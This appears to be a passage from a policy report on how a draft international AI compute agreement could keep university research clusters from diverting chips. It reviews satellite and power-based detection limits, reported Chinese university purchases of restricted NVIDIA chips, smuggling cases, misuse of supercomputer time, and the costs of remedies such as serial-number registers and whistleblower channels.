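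Satellite images reliably reveal sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, the power used by roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Such a site needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit comes from a program by Joshua Clymer that searches satellite images for data centres. It found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, including a small university cluster.

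Electricity records are also of limited use for finding diverted chips. A power company can see a 10-megawatt load that runs day and night, but smelters, cryptocurrency mines and large university campuses have such loads too. A 100-kilowatt cluster is hard to distinguish from millions of ordinary commercial customers.

The table combines these signs with Scher and colleagues' judgement of how hard clusters of each size are to find. The times are based on the same training speed as before.

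| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Visible from outside | Difficulty according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 2.8 hours | Very large site and power supply | Easy to find |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | Unusual cooling for the building's size | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | Ordinary commercial chillers | Unclear |
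| 100 | 100 kW | 4 months | Fits in a 12-metre container | Quite difficult below this size |

The two groups broadly agree, but neither tested its judgement by hiding a cluster and sending inspectors to look for it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip figure rests on one study of public images. Intelligence agencies may do better, but an owner who tries to hide a site may make the search much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed facilities with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. They also leave out legal and commercial obstacles, and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. These omissions matter for a university machine because the government that owns it might also be responsible for policing it.

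The satellite limit is more than 600 times the registration line of 16 H100-equivalents, and nearly all university clusters fall between the two. For clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents, Scher and colleagues expect domestic authorities to rely mainly on mandatory reporting, payments to owners who come forward, sting operations and monitoring of the black market. They rate sales records as only partly reliable for clusters of this size.

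Most universities should be easy to find, since they buy through recorded tenders and have little reason to hide a machine. Owners who avoid such records are harder to find, and banning university research would not remove them. A research tier does make the problem somewhat worse, because it maintains a legal chip trade from which people can divert chips.

Scher and Thiergart recommend putting more effort into tracking chips than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers may learn to spread a training run over many small sites. If authorities tracked every new chip, they would have to search for old ones in a single large effort when the agreement began. The stock of undeclared chips would then shrink as they wore out, although better training methods would make each remaining chip more useful.

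### Restricted chips at Chinese universities

In the best-documented cases at research institutions, universities obtained chips that American export controls were meant to keep from them. This differs from diverting chips out of a declared facility.

In November 2026, Reuters reported on 26 Chinese procurement and corporate records from that year. The table lists the deals for which the Hindustan Times article *Nvidia H200 chips reach Chinese universities through local suppliers and rented servers* gives both the number of chips and the price. The A100 and A800 are older NVIDIA chips.

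| Institution | Chips | Price in yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | 2 H200s | 874,700 |
| Shenzhen University | 3 H100s | 769,800 |
| Beihang University | 4 A800s | 489,000 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | 1 H100, in a server | 355,000 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | 4 A100s | 344,000 |
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | 16 H200s, rented for seven months | 882,700 |

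Northwestern Polytechnical University, in Xi'an, does research on military aircraft and missiles. It has been on an American trade blacklist since 2001, and the United States normally refuses licences for exports to it. Its management school bought two Nvidia H200 chips from a little-known Chinese supplier for about $123,000. The purchase came to light because the university published the procurement record on its website. The record does not show where the supplier got the chips or whether anyone broke American law, according to Financial Express' *China military-linked university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist*.

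The rented chips are the most relevant to AI training. In January 2026 the university's cybersecurity school signed two contracts, each for a server with eight H200s, for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are both forms of post-training. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so at the speed assumed earlier one server could perform about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP in seven months. That exceeds the 10^23 FLOP limit for post-training in the draft by Scher and colleagues. However, the school would have had to keep the server busy almost all the time, and the records do not show how large its training runs were.

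Renting was also much cheaper. The school paid about as much to rent 16 chips for seven months as the management school paid to buy two. A control that tracks chips to their buyers misses rentals, because the university never takes delivery. The January 2026 US rules allowing some H200 exports to China require safeguards against remote use by blacklisted institutions, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia's China Problem Deepens as Blacklisted, PLA-Linked University Acquires H200 Chips*. But the procurement records give few details about where the rented servers were or how their chips had reached the supplier.

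The purchases in the table total 14 chips. Even if one university had bought them all, they would not have formed a covered cluster under the draft agreement. Export controls, by contrast, are meant to deny these universities any chips at all, which is much harder to enforce.

An earlier Reuters review found larger purchases. The Straits Times' *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro and Dell servers* reports that ten Chinese institutions obtained restricted chips through resellers between November 2023 and February 2024, just after the United States tightened its rules. The buyers included the Chinese Academy of Sciences, two universities, a space science centre and a provincial earthquake agency. Each bought several servers with a few dozen chips, according to Dnews' *«Ψυχρός πόλεμος» ΗΠΑ*, a Greek report on the same review. If the chips were H100s, a few dozen would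 be enough for a covered cluster. Analysts told Reuters the chips could be useful for training AI models, but the reports do not show that anyone trained one.

Reuters could not determine whether the sellers had bought their stock before the rules changed. NVIDIA said the products in the tenders had been widely available earlier, and that the tenders did not show its partners had broken the law.

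Reporters found these deals in public tender records, which cover only part of what Chinese state bodies buy. Chinese law does not forbid the purchases, so the buyers had no reason to hide them. If China had signed a treaty that made such purchases illegal, they would probably not appear in public tenders. The cases are therefore better evidence of how easily small numbers of chips pass through resellers than of how easily an inspector would catch a university that wanted to hide them.

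### Smuggling by dealers

Dealers have allegedly moved far more chips than these universities bought. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China by late 2025.

On 1 October 2026, American authorities arrested the owner of a California computer company and accused him of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China (US Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). Prosecutors say he gave manufacturers false documents naming customers in Malaysia and Singapore, then had the servers sent on to China. No court has ruled on the charges yet, and none of them concerns a university.

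*California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes one order in the indictment, for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million. Such servers usually hold eight chips each, so the order probably contained 216 H100s, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 54 days. At the same price, $300 million would buy roughly 8,500 chips. This is only a rough estimate of the number involved, because some of the servers held older chips. Even a cluster of 8,500 would be slightly too small for satellites to find reliably.

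The indictment relies on bank records and emails, and the arrest came about two years after the last alleged shipment. Enforcement at that speed may be enough to punish a smuggler, but it is too slow to stop a training run that takes weeks.

Other cases suggest this one is not exceptional. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting billions of dollars' worth of NVIDIA chips to China, and he pleaded not guilty (The Straits Times, *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*). In September, Taiwanese authorities indicted nine people over exports of a newer chip, the B300 (Tom's Hardware, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*).

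Export controls have depended heavily on what the exporter and the buyer write on a form, and these cases show that such forms are a weak safeguard. A treaty that let a university buy chips merely by certifying that they were for research would have the same weakness, and dealers could name universities as the buyers of chips meant for someone else. The cases do not refute Koopmanschap and Barten's claim that authorities could track new chips, because no government yet follows every chip from factory to installation.

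### Misused machine time

People can divert a research machine without moving its chips. Cryptocurrency mining is the best-known example. In 2014 the inspector general of the US National Science Foundation reported that a researcher had used more than $150,000 worth of supercomputer time at two universities to mine bitcoins worth at most $10,000. In 2020, intruders used stolen login details to break into several European academic computing centres, and in at least one incident they used the machines for mining.

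Neither case involved AI training, but they point to different weaknesses in access control. The American researcher already had permission to use the machines, so checking his identity would not have stopped him. The European intruders had no permission, and better login security might have kept them out.

At the 2024 rental price used earlier, the $150,000 of stolen time would pay for a training run of about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is above the draft's monitored threshold but only 3% of its cap. A computing centre should find it much easier to notice the theft of enough time for a run at the cap, provided someone compares each project's usage with its allocation. This check protects against a dishonest user but is little help if the centre's managers or their government are behind the run.

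### What the remedies would cost a university

The draft by Scher and colleagues contains four main remedies against diversion. The table shows which failures each would address.

| Remedy | Prohibited job at a declared site | Chips moved elsewhere | Cluster never declared | Main cost to a university |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of serial numbers | No | Yes, with repeated counts | Only if compared with sales records | Staff time |
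| Notice before transfers | No | Yes | No | Delays to moves and perhaps repairs |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little money |
| Shared sites for small clusters | Partly | Yes | No | Moving the machine and losing physical access |

A register with serial numbers lets inspectors notice when someone has replaced a fast chip with a slower or broken one, which a simple count would miss. The draft calls for serial numbers only "where available", and a number printed on a label may not be enough. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that court records in five American smuggling cases include accounts of relabelled goods. Inspectors would do better to read an identifier from the chip itself. Updating the register every 90 days is a small task for a university with 50 chips. The register would not record rented time or what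 the chips compute.

Requiring owners to report transfers in advance helps even though a thief would not comply. Inspectors who find a chip missing do not have to prove what it was for, because moving it without approval is already a violation. The burden on owners depends on how strictly officials apply the rule to repairs. If 2% of the chips in a 10,000-chip machine fail each year, its operators would remove about four a week, and filing a separate 14-day notice for each would be a nuisance. The draft lets owners report emergency moves afterwards. A similar rule for routine repairs, with the broken chips kept under seal, would reduce the burden on universities while still letting inspectors track the hardware.

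Whistleblowing is the only remedy in the table that addresses all three failures. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful for international verification at every cluster size down to 16 H100-equivalents, because they can tell foreign inspectors things that no instrument would reveal. Whistleblowers are rated only somewhat useful to domestic authorities, who have other sources. The draft provides incentives and protected channels for reporting.

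Universities may be well suited to reporting diversion, since students, technicians and visiting researchers often share a machine and can see who is using it. But a doctoral student who reports a supervisor risks losing a reference or a place to work, and a foreign student may also risk losing a visa. A reporting channel outside the university would be safer for them than one run by its administration. Small clusters remain a problem because fewer people know about them.

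Moving small clusters into shared sites would make it much harder to remove chips quietly. Of the eight sources that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only the November 2025 draft includes this measure, while seven include a registry of chip locations. It is the most expensive remedy for a university, which might have to abandon a computer room it had recently paid for. Scher and colleagues note that if an owner refused to sell or move its chips, the American government could take them for public use, but would have to pay compensation.

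Chips that report their location might eventually make some of these moves unnecessary. Scher and Thiergart describe a chip that responds to signals from servers in known places, and the delay in its reply shows roughly how far away it is. A university could then keep its machine on campus, and inspectors would learn only its general location. The method needs new or modified chips and would not check what they run. Anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could also fake its location.

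Shared sites make chips harder to steal, but they could also let a prohibited job finish much sooner. If 100 universities moved clusters of 100 H100-equivalents into one building and connected them, the combined machine could reach 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours, whereas one cluster would take four months. Keeping each university's chips on a separate network would avoid this, and the universities would lose no capability they had before the move.
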